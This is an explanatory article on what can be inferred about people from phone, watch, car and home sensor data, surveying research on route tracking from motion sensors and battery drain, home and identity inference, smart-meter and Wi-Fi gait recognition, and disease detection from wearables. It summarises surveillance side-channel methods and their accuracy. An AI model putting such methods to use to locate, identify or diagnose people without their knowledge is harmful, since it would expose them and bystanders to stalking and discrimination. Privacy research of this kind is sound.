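# What AI models can infer about people from device sensor data, and when they should hold back

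## What devices report and what counts as an inference

Device telemetry is the readings that a phone, watch, car or household appliance produces in the background, such as movement, location, light, nearby Wi-Fi networks, battery level, heart rate and power use. Manufacturers fit the sensors for ordinary reasons. An accelerometer lets the screen turn when the phone is tipped over, and a smart meter lets the electricity company take readings without a visit. But the readings also provide evidence about the person who carries the device or lives with it. The place where a phone lies still every night from eleven to seven is probably its owner's home. If it lies still during the day instead every other week, the owner may work shifts.

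A person or program can draw the conclusion "home" or "shift work" from those readings only by adding knowledge of how people live. An *inference* is a conclusion about a person that is not recorded in the data, reached by combining the data with outside knowledge. The fact being inferred, such as a home address, a pregnancy or an income, is an *attribute*.

Online advertisers have drawn inferences about people for about thirty years, mostly from structured records such as IP addresses, purchases and lists of visited pages (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*). Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also draw inferences from photos, calendars and free text. They already contain much of the outside knowledge needed, so nobody has to train a separate system for each attribute.

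### The main streams

Google sorts the sensors on Android phones into motion, position and environmental sensors, and most of these phones have at least an accelerometer and a magnetometer. iPhones have much the same sensors. The electricity figures below are British and come from *Smart meter data access and privacy*, a guide by Smart Energy GB, the national campaign for smart meters.

| Stream | What it measures | How often |
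|---|---|---|
| Phone: accelerometer | Acceleration along three axes, gravity included | Android: 5 times a second by default, normally up to 200. iPhone: usually up to 100 or more |
| Phone: gyroscope | Speed of rotation around three axes | Android: as for the accelerometer |
| Phone: magnetometer | Strength of the surrounding magnetic field | Android: as for the accelerometer |
| Phone: light sensor | Brightness of the surroundings | When the level changes |
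| Phone: location | Latitude and longitude | When an app asks, or continuously |
| Watch: heart rate | Beats per minute | Continuously in workouts and for 3 minutes after, otherwise at varying intervals |
| Watch: wrist temperature | Temperature at the skin | Every 5 seconds during sleep |
| Home: thermostat | Temperature, humidity, light and motion in the room | Ongoing |
| Home: bedside display with radar | Movement and breathing | Overnight, if the owner turns the feature on |
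| Home: smart meter | Total electricity used | To the supplier: half-hourly, daily or monthly. To a display in the home: every 10 seconds |

An accelerometer that takes 200 readings a second produces 720,000 in an hour. A walking person takes about two steps a second, so each step spans roughly a hundred readings. Meters record data far less often, but the UK government says the equipment can store at least 13 months of half-hourly data, or about 19,000 readings. Since Android 9, an app in the background receives no accelerometer or gyroscope data unless it runs a foreground service, a task that Android normally shows to the user in a notification.

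The watch rows describe the Apple Watch. According to Apple, outside workouts the watch measures heart rate when the wearer is still and occasionally during walks, so the time between readings depends on what the wearer is doing. Apple also offers an app that compares heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen and wrist temperature with the wearer's typical range, so the watch needs a history of readings before a single night's figure is informative.

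Some devices report data that software has already interpreted. Apple's *Core Motion*, the library through which apps get movement data, includes a watch service that reports the presence and strength of tremors minute by minute. Google tells owners of its Nest thermostats that it "may infer occupancy from detected motion". According to Google's privacy guide for the home, the thermostat can change the temperature when someone enters a room after a long absence, on the assumption that the person has just woken up or come home. Google saves derived information, such as sleep data, along with the readings. It also saves signal strength, battery charge and the other devices on the home network, which few owners would consider sensor data.

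### How apps get access

Android and iOS, the iPhone's operating system, run each app in a sandbox, a closed compartment from which the app must request access to anything sensitive. Google's *Permissions on Android* describes several types of permission. Android grants install-time permissions automatically, and Google says the ordinary ones pose very little risk to privacy. Runtime permissions, which cover location, contacts, camera and microphone among others, take effect only after the user agrees to a prompt. A few powerful operations, such as drawing over other apps, have their own page in the settings. For location, the user also chooses between a precise and an approximate position. *Redefining Location Privacy* (Clifford and Rulhania, 2026) says Android 17 makes this choice easier to see.

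An iPhone developer must also write a short explanation of how the app will use the data, which iOS shows in the prompt. Android's prompt names only the resource. Apple's and Google's app stores both require developers to declare how they handle data, but Radway and colleagues point out that neither company can check what happens once the data reaches a developer's servers.

Several sensors fall outside this system. Apps on Android and iOS can read the accelerometer, gyroscope and magnetometer without asking the user, so these are called *zero-permission sensors* (Perez, Mehrotra and Musolesi, 2026, *MarcoPolo*). Apple's *Device sensors* requires an explanation for pedometer data but lists none as necessary for accelerometer and gyroscope data. This is odd, because the pedometer counts steps from accelerometer and gyroscope data, and an app could do the same. Android has the same gap. According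 to the Android Open Source Project, apps have needed the user's permission since Android 10 to use activity recognition, which is the system's estimate of whether someone is walking or driving. An app could still make its own estimate from accelerometer readings, which need no permission.

Access to heart rate data is more restricted. On Android watches, Google requires a permission for it separate from those for location and activity, and newer apps need another to read body sensors in the background. Websites can face looser restrictions than apps. *Demystifying Progressive Web Application Permission Systems* (2025) examined websites that a user can install like an app and found that they could collect sensor data at up to 5,000 readings a second with no prompt. Before Android 17, any app could scan the home Wi-Fi network for televisions, cameras and speakers without a dedicated permission,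 Android Authority reported.

### Consent to data and consent to conclusions

A permission prompt lets you decide whether an app can access a resource, such as your photos or calendar, but not whether it may use that resource to work out that you are pregnant. Radway and colleagues, who had a language model draw inferences from volunteers' phones, argue that an app with access to a photo gets both the data in the file and whatever inferences the photo makes possible.

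Part of the problem is that users decide on access to one resource at a time, while an inference can draw on all of them and on months of history. Apple warns developers that single samples may be harmless even when a larger set is sensitive. Software also improves after people consent. Someone who agreed to share their movements in 2020 did so in light of what software could infer from them at the time, but better software can analyze the same records later.

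A smart meter records only a home's total electricity use, but people with access to the readings can sometimes infer which appliance is running. A British kettle draws two or three kilowatts for a few minutes, and little else does in a sleeping house, so a rise of that size in the ten-second readings suggests that somebody is up and in the kitchen. Half-hourly readings blur the rise without always hiding it. The Smart Energy GB guide tells households that the meter doesn't know when they turn appliances on or off, so a midnight hot chocolate habit can stay secret. Readers can easily mistake this assurance about what the meter records for one about what others can infer. Under the UK government's *Smart meters* (2025) guidance, households control who may see their data, how often and for what purposes, except where regulated purposes such as billing require it, but this control does not change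 what anyone who holds the data can infer from it.

Some inferences stay within what the user agreed to. A person who gives a weather app their location expects it to work out which town they are in. The harder cases are conclusions the person could not have foreseen when asked for permission, and more capable models can draw more of them.

### Disclosure, memorisation, stored facts and inferences

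People often confuse four ways in which an AI system can reveal something about a person. In *disclosure*, the user states the fact or hands over a record that states it. *Memorisation* can happen when a model's training data includes text about a person. The model may encode that text in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and reproduce it later, possibly to a stranger. A *stored fact* is something that a system noted during earlier use and keeps outside the weights to look up again, as ChatGPT does with its saved memories. An *inference* is a fact that the model works out from data in which nobody has written it down.

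Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, illustrate the difference with a user called Alice, who asks a chatbot to help her write an email requesting sick leave. She has not told it what her job is, how she gets on with her manager or anything about her health. A model with ordinary knowledge of workplaces can make a plausible guess at all three. (Engineers also use "inference" for the mere running of a trained model, which is a different sense altogether.)

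The distinction matters because removing a name from the training data or deleting a saved memory does little to stop a model from working the fact out again. Most research on AI and privacy has studied other problems. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) classified 1,322 papers from the past decade and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with protecting chats from direct exposure. The remaining 8% covered inference, leaks through AI agents, and aggregation, in which a model searches out facts that are already public. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot's research tool found the name of somebody's cat in a comment buried in a web page's code. This is a privacy problem but not an inference, because the page stated the name.

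Monteiro and colleagues describe a system that makes inferences in two steps. It extracts explicit facts from what the user provided, then derives higher-level attributes from those facts. In their example, the facts are that a user woke up with a fever again and that she offered to send a client's work that same night. From these, the system infers a possible ongoing health problem and, with 78% confidence, a feeling of pressure to work while sick. The software links each attribute to the messages behind it, so a user can see what it is based on.

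Telemetry fits this scheme with one complication. In a chat, the first step is close to copying, because the user wrote the fact down. A sensor produces only numbers, which software has to classify as "walking" or "someone is at home" before anything can be inferred from them. The software can misclassify them. Google, for example, warns that its bedside display may attribute another person's coughs and snores to the owner. The facts from the first step are therefore estimates, and an error in one passes into every attribute that the second step derives from it. The two steps are still worth separating, because getting from a description of a moment ("tremor present in this minute") to a description of a person ("has Parkinson's disease") takes medical knowledge that no accelerometer supplies.

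The distinction between reports and inferences blurs again when a system stores its inferences alongside facts. Unless the system also records its confidence and the evidence for each inference, later readers can't tell that it began as a guess.

### Who draws the inference

The app that collected the data has whatever the user gave it access to, plus readings from sensors that need no permission, and it may pass the data on. Radway and colleagues describe how apps, websites and wearables supply data to brokers, who combine it with public records and sell it. Some buyers use it to target advertisements and others to decide who is eligible for public benefits. An advertiser at the end of this chain may receive only a label, such as "expecting a child", and no sensor readings.

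The platform, meaning the company that runs the operating system or the cloud service, can often see more than any single app. How it uses that information depends partly on its policies. Google states that it does not use home sensor readings to personalise advertisements, though it may promote an energy-saving programme to a household based on its thermostat readings. In a study by Monteiro and colleagues, ChatGPT users were much more comfortable with the platform using inferences about them than with advertisers or third-party apps doing so.

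The user's own assistant is a language model that may have access to messages, calendar and sensor data at once and can send or book things for the user. It draws inferences to be useful. It can also draw an *unrequested inference*, one that the user neither asked for nor needs for the task they set, even if nobody intended it to.

Finally, a partner, parent or housemate may pick up the device. Anyone with access to the Nest Hub, Google's bedside display, can review the most recent sleep session. The data may be about someone other than the owner, since children and other family members who sleep in the monitored spot affect the readings. Google asks owners to inform people nearby and get their permission first, but leaves it to the owners to do so. A person who appears in the data from someone else's device in this way is a *bystander*, and never saw a permission prompt.

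### Base rates and advantage over guessing

Researchers usually report how well a method infers an attribute as a percentage of correct answers. That percentage means little without the *base rate*, which is how common the attribute is in the population. If 70% of an app's users are employed, a program that ignores the data and always answers "employed" is right 70% of the time. A method's *advantage over guessing* is its accuracy minus the accuracy of the best guess made without the person's data. In this example, a method that uses sensor data and is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 5 percentage points.

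Perez and colleagues used only magnetometer readings to infer which of six types of place a phone was in. In places that were new to the method, it was right 40.5% of the time, compared with about 16.7% for random guessing. Random guessing is the best alternative without sensor data only if the six types are equally common. They won't be in someone's actual week, so a person who knew which types of place people frequent could guess correctly well above 16.7% of the time.

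If the data carries almost no information about an attribute, a guesser who knows the population well will, on average, do hardly better than the base rate. Monteiro and colleagues write that the user's input and the inferred attribute may share little information in the technical sense, and that world knowledge and population statistics still make the attribute recoverable. Taken strictly, this explanation is incomplete. A capable model gains its advantage from information in the data that a less knowledgeable reader would miss.

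For rare attributes, the measure can mislead in the other direction. If 20 of 1,000 users are pregnant, answering "no" for everyone is 98% accurate but identifies none of them. A method that flags 40 users, 15 of them correctly, makes 30 errors (25 false alarms and 5 misses), so its accuracy is 97% and its advantage over guessing is minus one point. Yet a flagged user has a 37.5% chance of being pregnant, compared with 2% for users overall. That is high enough to be useful to a company selling prams, but the method also wrongly labels 25 people as pregnant.

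## Inferring location, identity and daily routine from sensors

Software can often work out where a phone has been from its motion sensors, even though they do not record location, because cars keep to roads, and roads differ in their bends, junctions and lengths. It can also use people's habits, since most people sleep in the same place every night and leave for work at about the same time. These methods do badly when roads are alike, as in a city built on a grid, or when routines vary, as with someone who works irregular shifts.

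### Routes from turns and stops

In principle, software can track a phone by adding up its movements from a known starting point, a method called dead reckoning. But small errors also add up. In a city, the error can reach 100 metres after six minutes, according to research that Perez and colleagues cite. Software can correct much of this drift by using a street map to rule out paths that cut through buildings.

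Han and colleagues (2012), in *ACComplice*, used a phone's accelerometer to infer a driver's path and starting point. They located the driver to within 200 metres, which is close enough to identify a neighbourhood but not a house. They call this comparable to handheld GPS, but that overstates the accuracy, because a GPS receiver with a clear view of the sky is usually accurate to about ten metres.

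Four years later, Narain, Vo-Huu and colleagues added the gyroscope and magnetometer in *Inferring User Routes and Locations using Zero-Permission Mobile Sensors*. Their software first converts a public street map into a network of road segments and records the angle of every turn and the curve of every road. It then reduces the gyroscope readings to a sequence of turns and bends. The accelerometer shows when the car is stopped, so that waiting at a red light doesn't count as driving time, and the magnetometer gives a rough compass heading. The software scores possible routes by how well they fit this sequence and lists the best ones. It needs roughly the area where the driver lives or travels, but not the starting point of the trip.

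A 90-degree right turn fits thousands of junctions, but a 75-degree right turn followed by forty seconds of driving, a gentle bend and a sharp left fits far fewer. If each turn and the drive before it ruled out nine in ten of the remaining routes, six turns would reduce a million candidates to one. Real turns rule out fewer, partly because the phones' measurements of turn angles were typically off by seven or eight degrees.

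Four drivers tested the method on about 70 routes each in Boston and nearby Waltham, 980 kilometres in total. The true route came first on the list for 13% of the Boston trips and was in the top ten for 30%. In Waltham, the figures were 38% and 60%. Even a small city has billions of possible routes, so random guessing would almost never succeed. Narain and colleagues add that someone who collected these lists over several days could look for a route that recurs, which is probably the commute.

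The results depend heavily on street layout. In simulations of 11 cities, the method did best in Concord, Massachusetts, where roads curve and junctions vary. Manhattan had the smallest road network of the 11, but the method did poorly there because so many of the streets are straight and parallel. Traffic also matters. The researchers attribute much of the gap between the two cities to Boston's congestion, which made the driving time between turns harder to estimate.

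The test drivers also met conditions that most people don't. They kept the phone in a fixed position, waited at least ten seconds before setting off, made at least three turns and never began a trip by reversing. Picking up the phone at a red light would break the first condition. *CAN-Trace Attack* (2025) reports that an earlier method, which matched turns measured by a phone's magnetometer to junctions, performed worse when drivers or passengers moved the phone.

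Software can recognise a repeated journey without a map. Nawaz and Mascolo (2014), in *Mining Users' Significant Driving Routes with Low-power Sensors*, compared the turning movements of different drives and recognised routine routes about as well as GPS did, wherever the phone was in the car. On its own, a match shows only that Monday's and Tuesday's drives followed the same route. But if the driver shares a location once on the way, say to find a petrol station, all the other drives on that route can be linked to that place too.

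Trains are easier to track in one respect, because they follow fixed routes. *We Can Track You If You Take the Metro* (2015) used accelerometer readings to infer which stretch of a metro line a passenger had travelled. The method was right 89% of the time for trips of four stations and 92% for trips of six. The researchers tested it on a single line and first had to collect labelled recordings from parts of that line.

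### Routes from battery drain

A phone that is far from a mobile mast, or behind a building, has to transmit more strongly and can use 50% more power than one with good reception. Masts and buildings stay where they are, so power use tends to rise and fall in a similar pattern whenever a phone travels the same road. In *PowerSpy* (2015), Michalevsky, Schulman and colleagues tested whether this pattern reveals the route. At the time, any Android app could read the phone's total power use without permission.

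Total power use also includes the screen, music and every running app. But a song drains the battery wherever the phone is, so over several minutes this noise does not consistently favour one route over another. To allow for differences in speed, the researchers used dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses one recording in time until it fits another as closely as possible.

In the simplest test, the researchers had already recorded every candidate route. With eight routes and ten recordings of each, the method picked the right one 85% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. With 29 routes and one recording of each, it was right 40% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. Both the number of routes and the recordings per route changed, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the drop in accuracy.

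A harder test took place in the centre of Haifa. The researchers recorded 35 road segments between 13 junctions, then drove new combinations of them with four phones. They gave the method the starting junction. The method did best on a phone that ran few apps and was the same model as the one used for the recordings. On that phone, its most frequent guess identified the final segment 65% of the time, against 33% for picking a feasible route at random. On the other three phones, it was right between 33% and 48% of the time, against 20% to 31% at random. The paper also reports 80% for the best phone, but this counts a success if either of two guesses was right, while the random method had only one guess.

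PowerSpy can't locate a phone that is standing still. It also needs recordings made in the same direction of travel, because a phone switches between masts at different points depending on where it came from. Closely spaced masts could also reduce the variation it relies on. It is therefore better suited to checking which of a few familiar routes a known person took to work than to finding a stranger in an unknown city.

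### Routes from a car's own data

Cars produce cleaner data than phones because their sensors stay fixed in place, while a phone moves between pockets and cup holders. A car's internal network carries its speed, steering angle and pedal positions, and insurers, fleet operators and manufacturers collect some of these signals. *Transforming Speed Sequences into Road Rays on the Map with Elastic Pathing* describes insurers that record only speed and claim that this protects privacy. The paper disputes the claim because drivers slow down for bends and stop at junctions, so a record of their speed can reveal their route. Its method for reconstructing the route needs a starting point, but an insurer usually knows its customer's home address.

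Steering is more informative than speed because it follows the shape of the road. *SPy* (Pesé, Pu and Shin, 2020) studied 58 trips in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and used steering angle alone to recover up to 71% of the exact routes, a figure that holds only for areas with moderately curvy roads. The study also asked 100 people how comfortable they would be sharing various kinds of car data. They were least comfortable sharing GPS location, while steering angle was about average. Drivers may well agree, then, to share a signal that can reveal much of what they would refuse to share as GPS data.

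In *CANTraj*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested route recovery on 776 ordinary drives by 94 people whose data they had not used to develop the methods. Given the starting point and initial heading, one method recovered 56% of five-minute routes from speed alone and 87% from speed and steering. A route counted as recovered if at least 80% of it lay within 50 metres of the inferred path. Using a map reduced the median error from 921 metres to 43 metres. A language model that chose among candidate routes from different methods did at least as well as the best single method.

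| Study | Data | Known in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narain and colleagues | Phone motion sensors and magnetometer | Approximate area | Exact route ranked first: 13% in Boston, 38% in Waltham |
| Michalevsky and colleagues | Phone battery drain | Recordings of all candidate routes | Correct route: 85% with 8 candidates, 40% with 29 |
| Pesé and colleagues | Car steering angle | Approximate area | Exact route: up to 71% on moderately curvy roads |
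| Wang and colleagues | Car speed and steering angle | Starting point and heading | Five-minute route: 87% |

The 13% and 87% in the last column come from different tasks, so they don't show a steady improvement. Narain and colleagues had to search a whole city for the starting point, while Wang and colleagues supplied it and inferred only the next five minutes of the drive. Wang and colleagues also didn't require an exact match to count a result as a success. The newer work does test several methods on the same drives and by the same measure, whereas earlier studies differed in their cars, roads and definitions of success.

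### Home, workplace and the working week

Once software has a location trace, from GPS or one of these indirect methods, finding the device owner's home is simple. The software picks out stays, which are periods when the position hardly changes, and groups nearby stays into places. The place with the most night-time hours is probably home, and the one with the most weekday daytime hours, if different, is probably work. Sparse data is enough. If someone sleeps eight hours a night, an app that records their position once an hour collects about 240 readings a month while they sleep, nearly all from the same spot.

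The remaining stays add detail to the routine. A stop outside a primary school at 8:40 every weekday suggests that the person has a child, and an hour in the same church each Sunday suggests their religion. The times they leave and return show when the home is empty.

These rules fail for predictable groups of people. They label a night nurse's hospital as her home. Someone who cares for a parent every weekday appears to work at the parent's house, and a student who goes home at weekends has two plausible homes. Finding the right building is easier than naming the person who lives there, especially in a block of flats. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018), a survey, describes an experiment by John Krumm, who tried several rules for inferring drivers' home addresses and identities from their traces. The best rule correctly identified 9 of 172 drivers, or about 5%. But someone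 who already knows the driver, such as a former partner, needs only the building to find them.

The habits of a whole population can also reveal where and when a disguised dataset was collected. The publishers of YJMob100K, a public dataset of 100,000 people's movements in Japan over 75 days, replaced real coordinates with positions on an unlabelled grid and dates with numbered days. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, recovered both the coordinates and the dates. They compared the density of people on the grid with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, trying each possible rotation and mirror image, and found an almost perfect match with Nagoya.

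The researchers worked out the dates from when people in residential areas became active. Activity peaked sharply in the morning and evening on working days but not on weekends, which revealed the days of the week. Five weekdays looked like weekends, so they were probably public holidays. Between 2015 and 2024, only one starting date for the data, 15 September 2019, made all five fall on Japanese holidays. One of them, a Tuesday, was the day of the emperor's enthronement ceremony. Activity also fell sharply on the day Typhoon Hagibis struck, which supported the dating.

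Mishra and colleagues describe the recovered map as accurate to the metre, referring to the position of the grid. The grid's cells are about 500 metres wide, so the data still places each person only within a few streets. However, the map lets someone translate "cell 82, 135 on day 37" into a real neighbourhood and date, and compare them with other records.

### Why a few points identify a person

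Suppose one person in a thousand was near a certain station at 8 a.m. on Monday, and one in a thousand was near a certain gym at 7 p.m. on Wednesday. If the two were unrelated, only one person in a million would have been at both. In reality they are related, because many people who use the station also live near the gym, so it takes a few more location points to single someone out.

*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) measured how many location points it takes to single out a person, using 15 months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people. The records gave the time to the nearest hour and the location only as the nearest mast. Four randomly chosen points were enough to single out 95% of the people. Making the records coarser helped surprisingly little, because uniqueness fell much more slowly than resolution did. *There goes Wally* (2018) found that even with times rounded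 to an hour and positions to 125 kilometres, a person's full daily trace still had a 32% chance of being unique.

The time of a location reading helps identify a person as much as the place does. Thousands of people pass through a large station in a day, but far fewer are there at 8:04. *Spatio-Temporal Techniques for User Identification by means of GPS Mobility Data* (2015) found that adding the time raised uniqueness to nearly 100% in two of three GPS datasets, and to 89.5% in the third. It suggests that people's traces are so distinctive partly because of their homes and workplaces. Taxis, by comparison, share the same streets and ranks all day.

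A trace can be unique in a dataset without revealing whose it is. To attach a name, someone must know from another source where a particular person was at several of the recorded times. A colleague or spouse easily could, and so could a company with a second dataset that includes names. Matching two datasets is harder than one would expect from the uniqueness figures, because they rarely record the same moments. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* cites research that found large mismatches in time and place between datasets, and reports that earlier work had underestimated their effect. The 95% is best understood as the share of people whom an unusually well-informed observer could pick out.

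### Electricity and network traffic indoors

At home, most of the evidence comes from fixed equipment such as smart meters. Each appliance has a characteristic effect on the total power a meter records. A fridge adds roughly a hundred watts for part of every hour, day and night. A washing machine draws a lot of power while it heats water, then much less, in pulses, as the drum turns. Software finds sudden steps in the total, groups steps of similar size and pairs each rise with a later fall of the same size. The size of the step and the time between rise and fall suggest which appliance was on. Engineers call this non-intrusive load monitoring because nobody has to enter the house to attach a sensor to each device.

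Molina-Markham and colleagues, in *Private Memoirs of a Smart Meter* (2010), recorded the total electricity consumption of three homes every second for two months. Using standard statistical methods, and without first training software on those homes, they could make inferences about how many people were home and when the occupants slept and ate. The study shows that such inferences are possible, but three homes are too few to estimate how often they would be right elsewhere.

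One-second readings are also much finer than the half-hourly ones that British suppliers can collect. A three-kilowatt kettle running for three minutes uses 0.15 kilowatt-hours, which looks the same in a half-hourly reading as a 300-watt television left on for the whole period. Software separates appliances poorly at this resolution, and also when two of them draw similar power or one varies continuously. The broader routine is easier to see because a household's consumption usually rises when people get up and stays low when they are on holiday. Timers, solar panels and overnight car charging can mislead, though.

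Internet traffic from smart-home devices also reveals people's daily routines. Encryption hides the content of this traffic but not when a device sends data, how much it sends or which server receives it. In *A Smart Home is No Castle* (2017), Apthorpe and colleagues studied the traffic an internet provider could see from a sleep monitor, a security camera, a smart switch and a voice assistant. The server addresses helped identify the devices, and changes in the amount of traffic then showed what people were doing. The sleep monitor sent more data when its user went to bed or got up, and the voice assistant sent more when someone spoke to it.

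The inference needs very little data because each device has few uses. A burst of traffic from a sleep monitor at 3 a.m. probably means somebody is awake, whereas a burst from a laptop could mean almost anything. Apthorpe and colleagues examined four devices whose behaviour they could observe directly. In a home with thirty devices, several of which contact the same cloud company, an observer would first have to work out which device sent which traffic, and could mistake an automatic software update for human activity.

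A phone's light sensor can also reveal activity on a nearby laptop, even one that doesn't belong to the phone's owner. In *Side-Channel Attacks on IoT Data and Countermeasures*, Seyedkazemi (2025) used this sensor to infer which website or application was on a laptop's screen, with up to 80% accuracy in a controlled setting.

### Wi-Fi and people who carry no device

A human body absorbs and reflects radio waves, so someone walking through a room changes the Wi-Fi signals in it. Wi-Fi equipment measures such changes in normal operation. Many routers aim their signal at each connected device, a technique called beamforming, which requires regular reports from the devices on how the signal is arriving. The devices send these reports unencrypted, so anyone within range can record them with ordinary hardware and without the network's password.

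In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) tested whether the reports are enough to recognise people by their walk. At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, they recorded 197 volunteers walking past a router and four receivers, and got usable reports for 161. They trained a neural network on 80% of each person's normal walks and tested it on the rest. It identified the walker 99.5% of the time, compared with about 0.6% for random guessing. It still worked reliably when people walked quickly, wore a backpack or carried a crate of bottles, and accuracy was only slightly lower for a receiver in the next room.

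The network might have reached such a high figure by learning something about the room at the time of each visit instead of the person's walk. To check, the researchers tested it on recordings of the empty room, made just before each participant came in. Given two guesses, it identified the participant who came before or after the recording only 2.3% of the time, so the room alone explains little of the result.

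Other explanations are harder to exclude. Each person took part for up to an hour, so the training and test walks were probably minutes apart and in the same shoes. The volunteers were about 23 years old on average and avoided baggy clothes, skirts and heels. Todt and colleagues list reliability over longer periods as an open question. Accuracy fell below 5% when they trained the network on data from the best-performing receiver and tested it on data from any of the others. A recogniser trained in one café would therefore probably not work in another, and might need retraining if the owner moved the router.

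*A Survey on Wi-Fi Sensing Generalizability* (2025) names differences between devices, bodies and surroundings as the main reasons Wi-Fi sensing systems fail outside the conditions they were trained in. *From User Recognition to Activity Counting* (2026) still calls people and rooms absent from the training data a central challenge, and notes that existing remedies need something extra, such as sample data from the new setting.

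The experiment also could not show how the Karlsruhe network would handle strangers, because the network always had to choose one of the 161 people it was trained to recognize. In a public place, nearly everyone would be a stranger to the system. If an improved version wrongly matched only 0.5% of strangers, and one passer-by in a thousand was someone it was meant to identify, it would raise about five false alarms for each correct match.

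Wi-Fi sensing extends these inferences to bystanders who have no device of their own in the room, such as guests, cleaners, children and perhaps the neighbours. A smart meter also records a guest's shower if the water heater is electric, but the reading doesn't distinguish the guest from the owner, whereas Wi-Fi recognition could. Todt and colleagues note that many earlier papers nonetheless described Wi-Fi identification as protecting privacy.

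In this work, to "identify" someone means to link their walk to an earlier walk by the same person, which does not in itself reveal their name. But the earlier recording may come with a label. Todt and colleagues give the example of people who pass a café on ordinary days with their phones, whose radio identifiers can serve as labels. Civil rights groups often advise protesters to leave their phones at home, but someone who does so and passes the same café on the way to a demonstration could still be recognisable from their walk.

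## Inferring illness and mental state from movement, sleep and heart data

Many illnesses change how people move, how they sleep or how fast their heart beats, sometimes years before diagnosis. In Parkinson's disease, the brain gradually loses the cells that supply dopamine, a chemical it needs to control movement. *Detection of Parkinson's Disease Using Wrist Accelerometer Data and Passive Monitoring* lists the visible effects, including tremor, an uneven arm swing and shorter, slower strides. A wrist sensor can detect all of these.

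An infection tends to raise the resting heart rate and reduce how much a person walks, and a leg injury makes their gait less even. Beta blockers, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure and some heart conditions, keep the heart rate low all day, so data from a watch can reveal medication as well as illness. People with depression often sleep irregularly and stay at home more.

None of these changes is specific to one illness. People also walk slowly because they have arthritis, are with a toddler or are wearing new shoes. So a model has to learn which combinations of changes go with which condition, and how far each change departs from normal.

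### How a model learns to read the traces

The traditional method is to collect readings from people whose health is already known, then fit a model that links the readings to their health. This labelled data is expensive because someone has to run blood tests or get people to fill in questionnaires. Researchers now often start with a *foundation model*, which learns general patterns from a large amount of unlabelled data, and use labelled data only for a small last step.

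In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) built a model at Apple from 15 million weeks of data from about 162,000 iPhone and Apple Watch users. They used 27 measures that the devices calculate from raw readings, such as step count, walking speed, resting heart rate and overnight wrist temperature. Each week became a grid of 168 hours by 27 measures, with missing values marked. The model converted each grid into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It was trained to distinguish people by their weekly data, giving similar embeddings to two weeks from the same person and different embeddings to weeks from different people. For each condition, the researchers then fitted a simple formula that turns the embedding into a score.

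Other teams train their models on different tasks, such as filling in hidden parts of a record or predicting the next hour's step count, but the final stage is much the same.

Most of these studies report AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how common the condition is, which makes it useful for comparing models. But for the same reason, an AUROC of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of the people a model flags are ill.

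### Parkinson's disease before diagnosis

*Wearable movement-tracking data identify Parkinson's disease years before clinical diagnosis* (Schalkamp, Peall and colleagues, 2023) used data from UK Biobank, a long-running study of British volunteers. About 100,000 of them wore an accelerometer for a week between 2013 and 2015. Medical records showed that 196 of these people were diagnosed with Parkinson's more than two years later, with an average gap of just over four years. During the week of recording, they had moved less than healthy people of the same age and sex in every hour between 7 a.m. and midnight, and had woken more often at night. The most reliable sign was slowness during light activity.

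The researchers then tested whether a model could pick out individual future patients, using 113 of them. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged people who go on to get the disease, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. Ranking people at random gives a score equal to the proportion of the group who have the condition. The model scored 0.78 when the team compared the future patients with an equal number of healthy people of the same age and sex, where random ranking would score 0.5. It scored 0.07 when they compared them with 33,009 people from the general population, where random ranking would score about 0.003.

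The two results differ because the second test included about 290 other people for each future patient, instead of one. The future patients showed the same signs of disease in both tests. A score of 0.07 is about twenty times better than chance, but it still means about thirteen people are wrongly flagged for each one correctly flagged. Genetic data, blood tests and known early symptoms each scored only 0.01 on the same task, and lifestyle data scored 0.03.

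Of the other disorders the researchers examined, only depression was associated with reduced movement, and only after diagnosis. Their general-population group included people with osteoarthritis, dementia and other movement disorders, but they do not list depression among the conditions in that group. False alarms could therefore be more common in real use than in the study.

A follow-up study has made the result look weaker. In *Wearable Movement‐Tracking for Prodromal Parkinson's Disease Detection*, Kahl, Schalkamp and colleagues (2026) applied the original models to German and British volunteers with a sleep disorder in which people act out their dreams. Nearly 90% of people with this disorder eventually develop Parkinson's or a related dementia. The models' AUROC fell from 0.72 in UK Biobank to 0.62 in the British group and 0.59 in the German one. The new groups were small, and the drop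 in the British group could be due to chance. Kahl and colleagues also point out that UK Biobank often records Parkinson's diagnoses years late. Some people counted as future patients may already have had symptoms when they wore the device, in which case the models were detecting early disease rather than predicting it.

This is a serious problem for researchers who want to slow Parkinson's before symptoms begin, but it matters less for privacy. A company with a week of someone's wrist movements could still suspect undiagnosed Parkinson's before that person does.

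### Pregnancy, infection and injury

Erturk and colleagues tested Apple's foundation model on 57 tasks, and pregnancy gave one of the strongest results. A simple comparison model, which used weekly averages of the 27 measures plus age, sex and body mass index (BMI), had an AUROC of 0.804. The foundation model reached 0.864, and adding a second model trained on raw readings from the watch's optical pulse sensor raised this to 0.921. Because the simple model included age and sex, its 0.804 already reflects that pregnant people are mostly women of childbearing age.

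The researchers suggest that the two models work well together because pregnancy alters both the body and behaviour. The pulse sensor detects changes in circulation, while the other measures detect reduced exercise or changes in how someone walks. The combined model was weaker at spotting weeks with a respiratory infection (0.763) or an injury (0.688), but it still beat the simple comparison model (0.632 and 0.608). For diabetes, the pulse data alone did as well as the combination, at about 0.83.

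These labels came partly from surveys, in which people misremember or omit things. The participants had all chosen to join a health study and owned Apple devices. Erturk and colleagues say they can't tell how well the model would work on data from other brands.

### Larger models and simpler data

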